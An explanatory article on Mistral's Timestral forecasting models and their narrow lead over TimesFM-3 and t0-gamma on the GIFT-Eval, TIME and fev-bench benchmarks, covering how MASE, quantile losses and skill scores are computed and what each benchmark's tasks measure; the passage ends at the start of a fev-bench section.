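# Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 on the GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench forecasting benchmarks

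## Forecasting without retraining and how its errors are scored

On 15 October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released Timestral, a family of four models that forecast time series such as electricity demand, shop sales or sensor readings. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest model, with 209 million parameters, ranks first among pretrained zero-shot models on the three main public forecasting benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, ahead of Google's TimesFM-3.

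A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at regular intervals. Forecasting it means predicting the next stretch of values (the horizon) from everything up to a cutoff. The simplest methods require no fitting. A naive forecast repeats the last value across the horizon. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so with a daily season, the prediction for 3 p.m. tomorrow is the value at 3 p.m. today. This takes almost no computation and gets a daily or weekly rhythm roughly right, and all three benchmarks use it as their baseline.

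### One series at a time, or one model for all of them

ARIMA, a statistical method still in wide use, shows what forecasters did before pretrained models. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, take the name apart. The method works on the changes between consecutive values instead of the values themselves, which removes a trend ("integrated"). It predicts the next change from earlier changes ("autoregressive") and corrects the result with its own recent errors ("moving average"). With one term of each kind, the whole model is

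next change = φ × last change + θ × last error

and fitting it means finding the φ and θ that suit the history of this particular series. If φ comes out at 0.5 and θ at 0, a rise of 10 today leads to a forecast rise of 5 tomorrow. A retailer with ten thousand products fits ten thousand such models and refits them when buying habits shift, and nothing in the model for umbrellas helps with the model for sunscreen. Neural networks such as PatchTST do share parameters across many related series, but their users typically train them from scratch on each dataset, so the problem returns one level up.

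A time-series foundation model is a single network trained once on a very large, mixed collection of series, after which its parameters stay fixed. To forecast a new series, the user supplies its recent history as input, called the context. All information specific to the new series comes from the context, while pretraining supplies the general patterns. The forecast is zero-shot if the developers neither trained nor fine-tuned the model on the dataset in question. Like ARIMA, the model uses the history of the series, but its parameters do not change in response.

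Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, the benchmark's documentation, defines "zero-shot" more strictly for its leaderboard. The label is only for models whose developers used neither the test data nor the training portion of any GIFT-Eval dataset. A "pretrained" model also runs unchanged on every dataset, but its developers may have used the training portions. A "fine-tuned" model is a pretrained model that is then trained separately for each dataset. Submitters choose the label themselves. Mistral's GIFT-Eval ranking covers 83 pretrained and zero-shot entries.

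Two years ago, it was unclear whether pretrained models forecast better than models fitted to the data at hand. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods and found that pretrained models did best on short horizons, but PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, did better on medium and long ones. A year later, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) found that all the pretrained models it tested were substantially more accurate than the best statistical and per-dataset methods. They were faster too: an ensemble of statistical methods took a median of 147 seconds per 100 series, while Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, took 0.8. Most of the *fev-bench* researchers worked at Amazon. Pretrained models now compete with each other at the top of the leaderboards, where the details of the scoring start to matter.

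### MASE

An average miss of 40 megawatts and an average miss of 3 jars of jam have no common unit. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, gets rid of the units by dividing the size of the misses by how far the seasonal naive method used to miss on the same series:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

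Here $y$ is the actual value, $\hat{y}$ the forecast, $T$ the cutoff, $H$ the number of steps to predict and $m$ the length of a season (12 for monthly data). The top line is the average size of the forecast error over those $H$ steps. The bottom line is the average gap, before the cutoff, between each value and the value one season earlier.

Suppose the past seasonal error is 10 and a model's four-step forecast misses by 6, 8, 5 and 7. The average miss is 6.5, so the MASE is 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. A benchmark repeats this calculation for every series in a dataset, usually from several cutoffs that move forward through the data, and averages the results.

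The 0.65 compares the model's error in the test period with the seasonal naive forecast's error in the past, so it doesn't quite mean "35% better than seasonal naive". The test period may have been unusually hard to forecast. If the seasonal naive forecast missed by 13 on average over those same four steps, its own MASE would be 1.3, and the model's error would be half as large. The leaderboards correct for this with a second division, described below.

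The 2024 GIFT-Eval paper scored point forecasts with the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value and so becomes very large when that value is close to zero. For example, a miss of 5 on a day with one sale counts as 500%. The leaderboard has since switched to MASE. A copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and leaderboards, includes the change note "change to MASE and geometric mean to aggregate results". Point-forecast scores in the original paper are therefore not comparable with the leaderboard scores on which Mistral and Google now compete. MASE can also become very large, because its denominator approaches zero for a series that hardly varies from season to season. Shchur and colleagues checked their tasks for this and found no such case.

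### Quantile forecasts and their loss

Someone deciding how much stock to hold needs to know how likely different levels of sales are. A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile for tomorrow's sales is 120, there should be a 90% chance that sales are below 120. TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026), while Timestral outputs 21.

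How does one score such a forecast, given that only one outcome ever happens? The usual answer is the quantile loss, which for level $q$ is

$$L_q = \begin{cases} 2q\,\left|y-\hat{y}\right| & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ lands above the forecast } \hat{y} \\ 2(1-q)\,\left|y-\hat{y}\right| & \text{if it lands below} \end{cases}$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast for sales is 120 and sales reach 150, the outcome is 30 above the forecast and the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 30 = 54. If sales reach only 90, the outcome is 30 below the forecast and the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6, one ninth as large.

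Because of this asymmetry, a forecaster minimizes the average loss by reporting the 0.9 quantile honestly. Raising the forecast by one unit adds 0.2 to the loss when the outcome falls below it and subtracts 1.8 when the outcome lands above it. The two effects balance when outcomes below the forecast are nine times as common as outcomes above it, which is the case at the true 0.9 quantile.

At $q = 0.5$, forecasts that are too high or too low are penalized equally, and the loss is the absolute error. The best point forecast under MASE is therefore the median of the possible outcomes, which for a spiky series can be a flat line with no spikes. Suppose a quantity is 0 in nine hours out of ten and 100 in the tenth, with no way of knowing which hour that will be. A flat forecast of 0 misses by 100 once, for an average error of 10. A forecast that puts the spike in the wrong hour misses by 100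 twice, for an average error of 20. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show a real example in *It's TIME*, where a forecast by TimesFM 2.5, an earlier Google model, had a respectable MASE of 0.662 on one stretch of data while missing the spikes that gave the series its shape. They recommend looking at plots as well as scores.

### WQL, SQL and CRPS

The benchmarks compute the loss at nine quantile levels, 0.1 to 0.9, and combine the results. They then use different methods to make scores comparable between series with large and small values.

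The weighted quantile loss (WQL) adds up the losses over all series in a task and divides by the sum of the actual values. The scaled quantile loss (SQL) first divides each series' loss by that series' past seasonal error, as MASE does, and then averages the results. The choice matters most when a dataset contains both small and large series. Suppose a small shop sells about 10 items a day, with a past seasonal error of 2, and a large shop sells about 1,000, with a past seasonal error of 100. A model's average quantile loss is 1 for the small shop and 80 for the large one.

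| | SQL | WQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 1 at the small shop, 80 at the large | (1/2 + 80/100) / 2 = 0.65 | (1 + 80) / (10 + 1,000) = 0.080 |
| Loss of 2 at the small shop, 80 at the large | (2/2 + 80/100) / 2 = 0.90 | (2 + 80) / (10 + 1,000) = 0.081 |

When the small shop's forecast gets twice as bad, SQL rises by 38% and WQL by about 1%. Shchur and colleagues chose SQL for fev-bench because it is the natural counterpart of MASE. GIFT-Eval uses WQL. Neither is wrong: a chain that cares about total stock may well prefer errors to count by volume. (The SQL formula in the fev-bench paper sums over the nine levels where the table above averages them, but the factor of nine cancels once one divides by a baseline.)

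The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares an entire predicted distribution with the value that occurred. It can be written as the quantile loss averaged over every level between 0 and 1. Aksu and colleagues approximate this average with a finite set of levels, such as the nine above, and divide by the actual values. The result is the mean weighted quantile loss (WQL), so "CRPS" and "WQL" refer to the same number on GIFT-Eval.

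This explains why Mistral's announcement labels one of its GIFT-Eval charts "GMean WQL" and the matching chart for TIME "GMean CRPS". Other accounts of the GIFT-Eval scores call the same metric CRPS throughout, including *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) by The Forecasting Company, which develops a rival family of models. TIME also computes its CRPS from quantiles.

The GIFT-Eval and fev-bench scores use no quantiles below the 10th percentile or above the 90th, so any of Timestral's 21 quantiles that lie outside that range do not affect its scores. A power trader worried about the one hour in a hundred when prices spike cannot tell from these leaderboards which model forecasts it better.

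### From a hundred tasks to one number

Each benchmark has roughly a hundred tasks, each of which is one dataset with a fixed sampling frequency, horizon and scoring rule. The tasks vary so much in difficulty that a MASE of 0.9 may be excellent on one and poor on another. The leaderboards therefore make the second division mentioned above, dividing the model's score on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task. For MASE, the result is called the normalized MASE, and a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast.

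The next step is to take the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n. For three tasks with ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.28 and its cube root is about 0.654. An ordinary average would give 0.667.

The geometric mean and the ordinary average are close here, but ordinary averages of ratios can contradict themselves. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 1. Dividing B's errors by A's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse. Dividing A's errors by B's makes A look 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way, so the models tie. Qiao and colleagues add that it is also less sensitive to a single extreme task.

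Dividing one model's score by another's compares the two models directly, because the seasonal naive baseline cancels. If one model scores 0.60 and another 0.66, the first has about 9% less error than the second (0.60 / 0.66 ≈ 0.91), averaged geometrically over the tasks.

Every task gets the same weight, although one GIFT-Eval task may hold tens of thousands of series and another a couple of dozen. With 97 tasks, no single task changes the total much, but it can change the third decimal. If a model with a score of 0.66 halved its error on one task and stayed the same on the rest, its score would drop to about 0.655.

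Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, reports a normalized GIFT-Eval MASE of 0.658 for the 209-million-parameter model. The Forecasting Company notes that both GIFT-Eval scores are relative to the seasonal naive baseline across the 97 tasks. The model's error is therefore about 34% lower than that of seasonal naive, as a geometric mean across tasks. The gain will be much larger on some tasks and small or absent on others.

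Qiao and colleagues score TIME with GIFT-Eval's procedure. They average the raw errors within each task, divide by the seasonal naive score for that task, and take the geometric mean over 98 tasks. Equal scores on the two benchmarks still do not mean equal quality, because the seasonal naive forecast, which copies last season, may work better on one collection of data than on the other. When Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual variables with a given property, such as a strong trend, instead of over tasks, the order of the models differed from the overall ranking. They regard the right level of averaging as an open question.

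Some announcements use average rank instead. In their post presenting TimesFM-3, Jain and Sen ranked the models from best to worst on each task, then averaged each model's ranks. Average rank ignores how large the differences between models are. If one model has ratios of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.80 on three tasks and another has 0.70 on all three, the first has the better average rank because it wins two tasks. But its geometric mean is 0.725, so it has more error overall. Google's charts in that post therefore can't be compared directly with Mistral's geometric means.

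### Skill scores

The fev-bench leaderboard turns the scale around, so that higher is better. Its skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, written as a percentage:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

where $E_r$ is the model's error on task $r$, $B_r$ is the seasonal naive error on the same task, and $R$ is the number of tasks, here 100. A skill of 50% means a ratio of 0.50, or half the baseline's error. A skill of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and a negative one means a loss. Two safeguards keep single tasks from wrecking the result: the benchmark cuts off any ratio below 0.01 or above 100, and a model that crashes on a task gets the seasonal naive score there, a ratio of 1.

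Two models can be compared by converting each skill to an error ratio, which is 1 minus the skill, and dividing one ratio by the other. Skills of 50% and 40% correspond to ratios of 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.50 / 0.60 is 0.83, so the better model has 17% less error. Subtracting the skills would suggest 10%. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the remaining error when skill is already high: going from 0 to 1% removes a hundredth, and going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. Mistral's chart of accuracy against model size plots 1 minus the skill for fev-bench, which puts it on the same kind of scale as the other two benchmarks.

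Skill also depends on which error the formula uses. In the fev-bench paper, Chronos-2 has a skill of 47.3% under SQL but only 35.5% under MASE on the same 100 tasks. Timestral shows a similar gap on GIFT-Eval, where Le Fil IA gives a CRPS of 0.446 and a MASE of 0.658, which are 55% and 34% below the baseline's. The gap probably arises because the baseline is worse at probabilistic forecasting, since repeating one old value gives a passable guess at the next value but a poor estimate of the spread around it. Timestral's skill of about 50% on fev-bench is calculated from SQL, so it does not show that the model forecasts better there than on GIFT-Eval, where the 34% reduction is in MASE.

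## The published scores and the margin over each rival

On the day Mistral released Timestral, its closest competitor was t0-gamma, a model from The Forecasting Company with about 256 million parameters. TimesFM-3 came behind both. *Timestral*, Mistral's technical report (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), lists the scores of 37 entries as of 15 October 2026. Among those outside the Timestral family, t0-gamma has the best score on all six metrics. Mistral's announcement includes all of these metrics except the fev-bench skill under MASE.

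| | Timestral-209M | t0-gamma | TimesFM-3 | Timestral's error below t0-gamma's | Timestral's error below TimesFM-3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIFT-Eval, normalized MASE | 0.6575 | 0.6608 | 0.6668 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | 0.4460 | 0.4520 | 0.4557 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| TIME, normalized MASE | 0.6262 | 0.6370 | 0.6398 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| TIME, CRPS | 0.5223 | 0.5340 | 0.5363 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
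| fev-bench, MASE skill | 39.49% | 37.99% | 37.82% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| fev-bench, SQL skill | 50.39% | 49.42% | 48.99% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

The two right-hand columns come from dividing one model's error by the other's, after converting the fev-bench skill scores back into errors. On fev-bench, Timestral's error under SQL is 2.7% lower than TimesFM-3's (49.61 / 51.01 ≈ 0.973), although their skill scores are only 1.4 points apart.

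### What the 0.003 refers to

On GIFT-Eval, Timestral leads TimesFM-3 by 0.0093 MASE, nearly three times its lead over the second-place model, t0-gamma. Some accounts of the release reduce it to the smaller lead, rounded to 0.003. A developer's blog post, *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE. I ran it* (slabb, 2026), puts that figure in its title without naming the second-place model. Le Fil IA identifies the model as t0-gamma, which scored 0.661 to Timestral's 0.658. The four-decimal scores confirm this and give a difference of 0.0033.

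Mistral's announcement says that Timestral beats the previous state of the art with two-thirds of the parameters. That description fits TimesFM-3, since Timestral's 209 million parameters are 63% of TimesFM-3's 331 million, but not t0-gamma, where the share is 82%. A reader could therefore assume that TimesFM-3 is the runner-up and mistake the "0.003" in a headline for Timestral's lead over it.

The 0.003 lead is the smallest in the table, and it applies to one metric on one benchmark, against one rival. A model scoring near 0.66 there would improve by more than that if it halved its error on just one of the 97 tasks. On TIME, Timestral leads t0-gamma by 0.0108 in normalized MASE, and its relative margin is widest on fev-bench.

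### How much better a lead of 1 to 3% is

Suppose TimesFM-3's forecasts of a region's electricity demand miss by 100 megawatts on average. If the GIFT-Eval margin carried over exactly, Timestral's forecasts would miss by 98.6 megawatts. The difference would be too small to notice on a plot, but a company that buys power every hour of the year might notice it in its accounts.

Google's previous upgrade is a more useful comparison. TimesFM-3 replaced September 2025's TimesFM 2.5 and cut error by 5.4% on GIFT-Eval (MASE), 4.3% on TIME (MASE) and 11.7% on fev-bench (SQL). Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 is about a quarter of that improvement on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and about half of it on TIME, which amounts to a few months of progress at the recent rate.

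On GIFT-Eval, ten of the entries that Petralia and colleagues compare have a MASE at most 3.1% higher than the leader's. Two little-known entries, Falcon-2.0 (0.6660) and Lingjiang2.0 (0.6664), are narrowly ahead of Google's TimesFM-3 under MASE. TimesFM-3 is sixth on that metric and fourth under CRPS. Falcon-2.0 drops from fourth under MASE to 21st under CRPS (0.4863), so it predicts the middle of the distribution much better than the spread. Timestral-209M is first under both, which makes its first place harder to attribute to the choice of metric.

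### Which entries count as rivals

Mistral compares Timestral with all 35 entries on the TIME leaderboard, all 37 on fev-bench, and 83 pretrained and zero-shot entries on GIFT-Eval. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), a paper on a language model for time series, counts 133 complete submissions in the copy of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard used for its evaluation, which was checked on 23 September, so Mistral's comparison leaves out roughly fifty entries.

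Some of these are statistical methods and networks trained separately for each dataset, which mostly score worse. Others are fine-tuned models, ensembles (which average several models' forecasts) and systems GIFT-Eval labels "agentic", which take several steps and use agents or language models to produce or choose a forecast. Many of those score better than any single model.

TW3Cast is a good example. According to Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, it was third of 130 entries by mean MASE rank on 14 September, behind two agentic systems. It contains no agent and no language model. Its core is a lookup table with one row for each of the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, and each row says what to run on that task. The options are:

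- a copy of Chronos-2, TiRex or Toto that Rochet fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data;
- a blend that includes such a copy;
- a blend of unmodified models;
- whichever candidate wins a trial on a held-back part of the training data.

Rochet made every choice on the training data and then froze the table before scoring.

TW3Cast's mean rank over the tasks is 19.4, compared with 33.8 for its best base model alone. Running the trial on every task gives a mean rank of 38.0, worse than always using the best base model, so the improvement seems to come from the fine-tuned copies and the blends.

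A lookup table over older models, such as TW3Cast's, can rank near the top of the full board, so ranking first may mean less when such systems are left out. Meyer and colleagues also leave them out of their rankings. They argue that these systems are built on top of pretrained forecasters, so a new pretrained model is a possible component of such a system, not an alternative to it. I think that's right for the question of which single model forecasts best. TW3Cast's table has no row for a retailer's own sales data, so the retailer would have to repeat the fine-tuning and selection, while Timestral runs on that data as it is.

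The argument is weaker for simple blends, which do carry over to new data. Racine.ai's RacineCast-1 is a fixed weighted average of four public models' quantiles, although the company describes it as agentic. The weights are 55% for one version of Toto 2.0, 20% for another, 20% for TiRex-2 and 5% for Chronos-2, and the blend requires no training. Racine.ai reports that it would have been first on the whole GIFT-Eval board of 7 July 2026 by both MASE rank and WQL rank. Someone who cares only about accuracy and can run four models should consider a blend like this before settling on any single model.

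These rankings don't show where Timestral would fall on the full board, because Rochet's snapshot is a month older than Timestral and uses mean rank, which doesn't convert into the geometric means in the table above.

The 83 remaining entries also differ from one another, because only the "zero-shot" label rules out training on GIFT-Eval's own training data. TiRex-2, a model from the company NXAI, has a pretrained entry that scores 0.6777 under MASE and a zero-shot entry that scores 0.6973. The 2.8% difference is twice Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 on the same metric. The labels suggest that this difference comes from the training data. If so, training data can affect the score more than all the differences between Timestral and TimesFM-3 combined.

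### One checkpoint, but sometimes two runs

All of Timestral-209M's scores come from one checkpoint (one saved set of weights), without ensembling. TiRex-2's developers, by contrast, trained different checkpoints for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench.

A single checkpoint can still make more than one forecast per series. In a common technique called symmetric averaging, the model forecasts both the series and an upside-down copy of it, and the software flips the second forecast back and averages the two. Petralia and colleagues use it in their speed tests of Timestral. The Forecasting Company uses it for t0-gamma's published scores, together with three other settings described in *tfc t0*, its software documentation. Those settings ignore missing values before the first observation, replace negative forecasts with zero if the history has no negative values, and round forecasts if the history contains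 only whole numbers.

These settings are fair, since each uses only the history of the series itself. But they are optional, and a user who runs t0-gamma without them may not get the accuracy in the table. Package versions before 0.6.0 also load t0-gamma's weights without an error message but produce worse forecasts, because they interpret parts of the model differently. The gap between first and second place is 0.5%, so a careless rerun of t0-gamma could easily make Timestral's lead look larger than it is.

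### Why TimesFM-3 has two fev-bench scores

In September, The Forecasting Company reported a fev-bench skill score of 48.7% for TimesFM-3, but Mistral's October table lists 48.99%. The difference is too large to be due to rounding. Timestral's error is 2.7% lower than TimesFM-3's using Mistral's figure, and would be 3.3% lower using the September figure.

The cause is unclear, but it must be specific to TimesFM-3's entry. Chronos-2, t0-beta, TiRex-2 and the two largest Toto 2.0 models have the same skill scores in both lists, to the one decimal place that the September list gives. A change to the tasks or to the seasonal naive baseline would have changed all of their scores.

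One candidate is a scoring rule that Meyer and colleagues describe. If a model's developers declare that they trained it on the dataset behind a fev-bench task, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. The rule applies to eight tasks for t0-alpha, The Forecasting Company's first model. Its official skill score is 42.2%, compared with 42.9% using its own forecasts.

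A correction to the list of overlapping datasets could therefore raise TimesFM-3's skill without any change to the model. TimesFM-3 has about 17% less error than Chronos-Bolt on average. If the gap on each task were about that size, switching about three tasks from Chronos-Bolt's score to TimesFM-3's own would raise the skill from 48.7% to 48.99%. This is only a guess, and a resubmission with slightly different settings would explain the change equally well. The October figure is the right one to compare with Timestral's because it is more recent and gives Timestral a smaller lead.

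### The smaller Timestral models

| | Timestral-123M | Timestral-28M | Timestral-5M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIFT-Eval, normalized MASE | 0.6589 | 0.6780 | 0.7049 |
| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | 0.4476 | 0.4610 | 0.4789 |
| TIME, normalized MASE | 0.6277 | 0.6382 | 0.6518 |
| TIME, CRPS | 0.5253 | 0.5344 | 0.5445 |
| fev-bench, MASE skill | 39.19% | 37.27% | 34.54% |
| fev-bench, SQL skill | 50.18% | 48.42% | 46.19% |

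The 123-million-parameter model is second on all six metrics, so Mistral would still be first without its largest model. This model only narrowly leads t0-gamma on GIFT-Eval (by 0.0019 in MASE, or 0.3%), but its error is 1.2% to 2.3% lower than TimesFM-3's across the six metrics, and it has a little over a third as many parameters.

The 28-million-parameter model is about a twelfth of the size of TimesFM-3. It has less error than TimesFM-3 on TIME, by 0.2% under MASE and 0.4% under CRPS. It has 1.7% more error on GIFT-Eval under MASE, and about 1% more on fev-bench under either metric. The smallest model, with 5 million parameters, ties with TimesFM 2.5 on GIFT-Eval under MASE (0.7049 against 0.7050) and beats it on the other five scores. TimesFM 2.5 has 231 million parameters and was Google's best forecasting model until August.

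Le Fil IA concludes that the gains from making Timestral larger level off quickly, while Petralia and colleagues take the improvement from 123 to 209 million parameters as a reason to train larger models. The scores support both readings, depending on the metric. On GIFT-Eval under MASE, each doubling in size cuts the error by about 1.3% between 28 and 123 million parameters, but by only about 0.3% between 123 and 209 million. On TIME under CRPS, the gain per doubling hardly changes (0.8%, then 0.7%). A single model size above 123 million parameters is too little evidence to tell a plateau from an unlucky training run.

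### The lead from August to October

Google took the lead on 31 August 2026, when Jain and Sen announced TimesFM-3 and reported that it had the best average rank among pretrained models on all three benchmarks, for both point and quantile forecasts.

Two weeks later, TimesFM-3 still had a comfortable margin in The Forecasting Company's September comparison of zero-shot models. IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM was second on GIFT-Eval, with a MASE of 0.6846. TimesFM-3's error was 2.6% lower, a wider lead than Timestral now has over TimesFM-3. Chronos-2 was second on fev-bench, with a skill of 47.3%. The Forecasting Company's new model, t0-beta, was third on both benchmarks, with a GIFT-Eval MASE of 0.6865 and CRPS of 0.4738, and a fev-bench skill of 46.7%. It was fifth on TIME by CRPS. It had a lower error than TimesFM-3 on only 25 of the 100 fev-bench tasks.

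The Forecasting Company then took about four weeks to overtake TimesFM-3 with its next model, t0-gamma, which scored 0.3% to 0.9% better on all six metrics. The new model has the same number of parameters and layers as t0-beta, but its error is 3.7% lower on GIFT-Eval under MASE and 5.2% lower on fev-bench under SQL. Some of this improvement may come from the four optional settings rather than the weights. The package version that correctly runs t0-gamma has a signature dated 13 October, so the model seems to have led for about two days.

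Mistral published Timestral on 15 October and submitted its results to the GIFT-Eval and TIME leaderboards. Petralia and colleagues' table shows the order on the day of the release, with Timestral-209M first, Timestral-123M second and t0-gamma third on every metric. Timestral was the third leader in 45 days, and each was ahead of the previous one by a few percent at most. At that pace, a ranking from mid-October could easily be out of date by December.

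## What GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench test

About half of the tasks in TIME use data from nature, particularly sea water. Nature accounts for 15 of the 97 tasks in GIFT-Eval and only 5 of the 100 in fev-bench. Each benchmark weights its tasks equally, so its score mostly measures performance in the fields with the most tasks.

| Number of tasks | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
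| Energy | 32 | 12 | 26 |
| Nature and weather | 15 | 48 | 5 |
| Web and cloud computing | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Transport | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Economics and finance | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Retail and sales | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Health | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Industrial machines | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The GIFT-Eval column is based on task counts inferred from the average ranks that Aksu and colleagues report for each field. For example, the mean rank of 18.22 in energy equals 583/32 to two decimal places, which suggests 32 energy tasks. The seven counts inferred this way add up to 97.

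A benchmark's mix of domains can decide which kind of model wins. In the 2024 comparison by Aksu and colleagues, the first version of TimesFM, a pretrained model, beat PatchTST, which was trained separately on each dataset, on economic and financial data. Their CRPS values relative to seasonal naive were 0.73 and 0.82. On cloud computing data, PatchTST scored 0.52 and no pretrained model scored below 0.72. With more economic tasks and fewer cloud tasks, the pretrained models of that year would have looked better overall.

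### GIFT-Eval

Researchers at Salesforce assembled GIFT-Eval from public collections. The data include the electricity use of 370 customers, the output of solar plants, road traffic, server loads, the weather in Jena and restaurant visits. About 100,000 of the 144,000 series are economic or financial, but these make up only six tasks.

Papers disagree about how many datasets this is. Aksu and colleagues count 23. Shchur and colleagues count 55, because they treat hourly and daily versions of the same data as two datasets. Of those 55, 34 appear with one forecast horizon and 21 with three, which gives 34 + 63 = 97 tasks. The other two benchmarks also look smaller if one merges the frequencies:

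| | Datasets, frequencies merged | Datasets, frequencies separate | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIFT-Eval | 23 | 55 | 97 |
| TIME | 39 | 50 | 98 |
| fev-bench | about 60 | 96 | 100 |

The comparison table in the fev-bench paper can also mislead. It lists 50 tasks for TIME without counting TIME's multiple horizons, although it does count GIFT-Eval's.

GIFT-Eval keeps the established horizon for well-known datasets, such as those from the M4 forecasting competition. For the rest, Aksu and colleagues chose a short horizon based on the data's frequency and field, then multiplied it by 10 and 15 to get medium and long horizons where the data allowed. Hourly data typically have horizons of 48, 480 and 720 steps, or 2, 20 and 30 days.

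One of the tasks uses seven hourly readings from a power transformer, including its temperature, over about two years (17,420 hours). A model that can handle only one series at a time receives the readings as separate series. The last tenth of the data is for testing. The model receives everything before that point and forecasts the next 48 hours. The cutoff then moves forward by 48 hours, and the model forecasts the next 48 with the actual values from the previous window added to its context. The results for all windows and all seven readings are combined into one of the 97 ratios in the final score.

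The medium and long tasks repeat this on the same readings. The test period fits 36 two-day windows but only two or three thirty-day windows, so the long score depends on very few starting points. The same transformer's readings also appear at 15-minute, daily and weekly intervals, for a total of eight tasks, and a second transformer supplies eight more.

Data from two electrical transformers therefore determine about a sixth of the GIFT-Eval score. If Timestral had about 8% less error than TimesFM-3 on those 16 tasks and tied with it on the other 81, that alone would produce its published overall lead of 1.4%. This example is hypothetical, and the real lead may well be spread more evenly. Still, the 97 tasks are much less varied than 97 unrelated datasets would be.

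GIFT-Eval also leaves out covariates. For example, the competition that produced the restaurant data supplied reservations as well as visitor numbers. A restaurant owner would certainly look at the reservations, but a model on GIFT-Eval doesn't get them.

### TIME

Qiao and colleagues built TIME because they saw four faults in earlier benchmarks. Researchers reused old datasets, rarely checked their quality, chose forecast horizons with no practical use in mind, and grouped results by field or frequency, which does little to explain why a model does well.

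They looked for data that benchmarks had rarely or never used, on government portals, in open repositories and competitions, and through industrial and academic partners. After removing unsuitable series by hand, they ran an automatic screening that:

- fills in missing timestamps and corrects misaligned ones;
- flags a variable if its five most common values make up at least half of the observations;
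- flags a variable if a statistical test cannot distinguish it from pure noise;
- replaces extreme outliers, meaning values more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median, with the last valid value;
- flags pairs of variables that are almost copies of each other.

Human reviewers made the final decisions about what to remove after a flag, with advice from Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. For example, they could treat some car parks as redundant if they fill and empty together, but they kept economic indicators that move together because the connection is part of how an economy works.

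This cleaning guards against tasks where a model scores well by luck or badly because of a broken sensor. It also makes TIME tidier than the data a company is likely to have, since a company can't leave noisy product lines out of its forecasts.

The horizons depend on how the forecast will be used and how far ahead one can predict. For hourly wind data in northeast China they are one day, three days and one week, since Qiao and colleagues consider hourly wind forecasts beyond seven days little better than noise. GIFT-Eval, by contrast, has a task of forecasting hourly weather in Jena up to 30 days ahead. Nobody can forecast the temperature at 3 p.m. four weeks from now from past readings, so a good forecast that far ahead is close to the usual daily curve, and the task mainly tests how well a model reproduces that curve.

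Singapore's car parks show how a TIME task works. The dataset records the availability of 354 car parks every 15 minutes from January to the start of June 2025, and the last week is the test period. The three horizons are:

- four hours (16 steps), for drivers who are choosing where to park, with 42 windows;
- one day (96 steps), for planning the next day's commute, with 7 windows;
- one week (672 steps), which covers the difference between weekdays and weekends, with 1 window.

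In the four-hour task, a model makes 42 forecasts for each of the 354 car parks, or 14,868 in total. These forecasts produce a single normalized MASE, one of the 98 used to calculate the overall score. The one-week task uses the same test week but has only one starting point. Anything unusual about that week in Singapore would therefore affect all 354 car parks at once.

Of TIME's 50 datasets, 24 have three horizons and 26 have one. Those with three include all 13 datasets from Australia's Integrated Marine Observing System, which measures currents, temperature, salinity and chlorophyll off the Australian coast. These 13 datasets account for 39 of the 98 tasks, so 40% of the TIME score measures how well a model forecasts conditions in Australian coastal waters. A 5% advantage on those tasks alone would produce Timestral's 2.1% lead over TimesFM-3 under MASE.

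"Fresh" means new to forecasting benchmarks, but some of the data are old. One dataset covers an online shop's daily sales from 2009 to 2011, and another covers American commodity production, mostly from the early and middle twentieth century. Three datasets, two on deliveries and one on factory sensors, are simulated.

TIME's most distinctive feature is its analysis by temporal pattern. Qiao and colleagues split each variable into a trend, a repeating seasonal part and a remainder. They then compute seven properties, such as the strength of the seasonal part and whether the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behavior stays stable over time. For six of these properties, they divide the variables at the median, which lets readers compare models on, for example, strongly and weakly seasonal data from any field.

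Among the 12 models tested, normalized MASE ranged from 0.565 to 0.846 on strongly seasonal variables, but only from 0.654 to 0.732 on weakly seasonal ones. The gap between good and bad models therefore came mostly from how well they used seasonal patterns. Chronos-2 did best on stationary data and TimesFM 2.5 on non-stationary data. Users who know what kind of data they have can learn more from this breakdown than from the overall ranking, particularly when the top models are as close as they are now.

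### fev-bench

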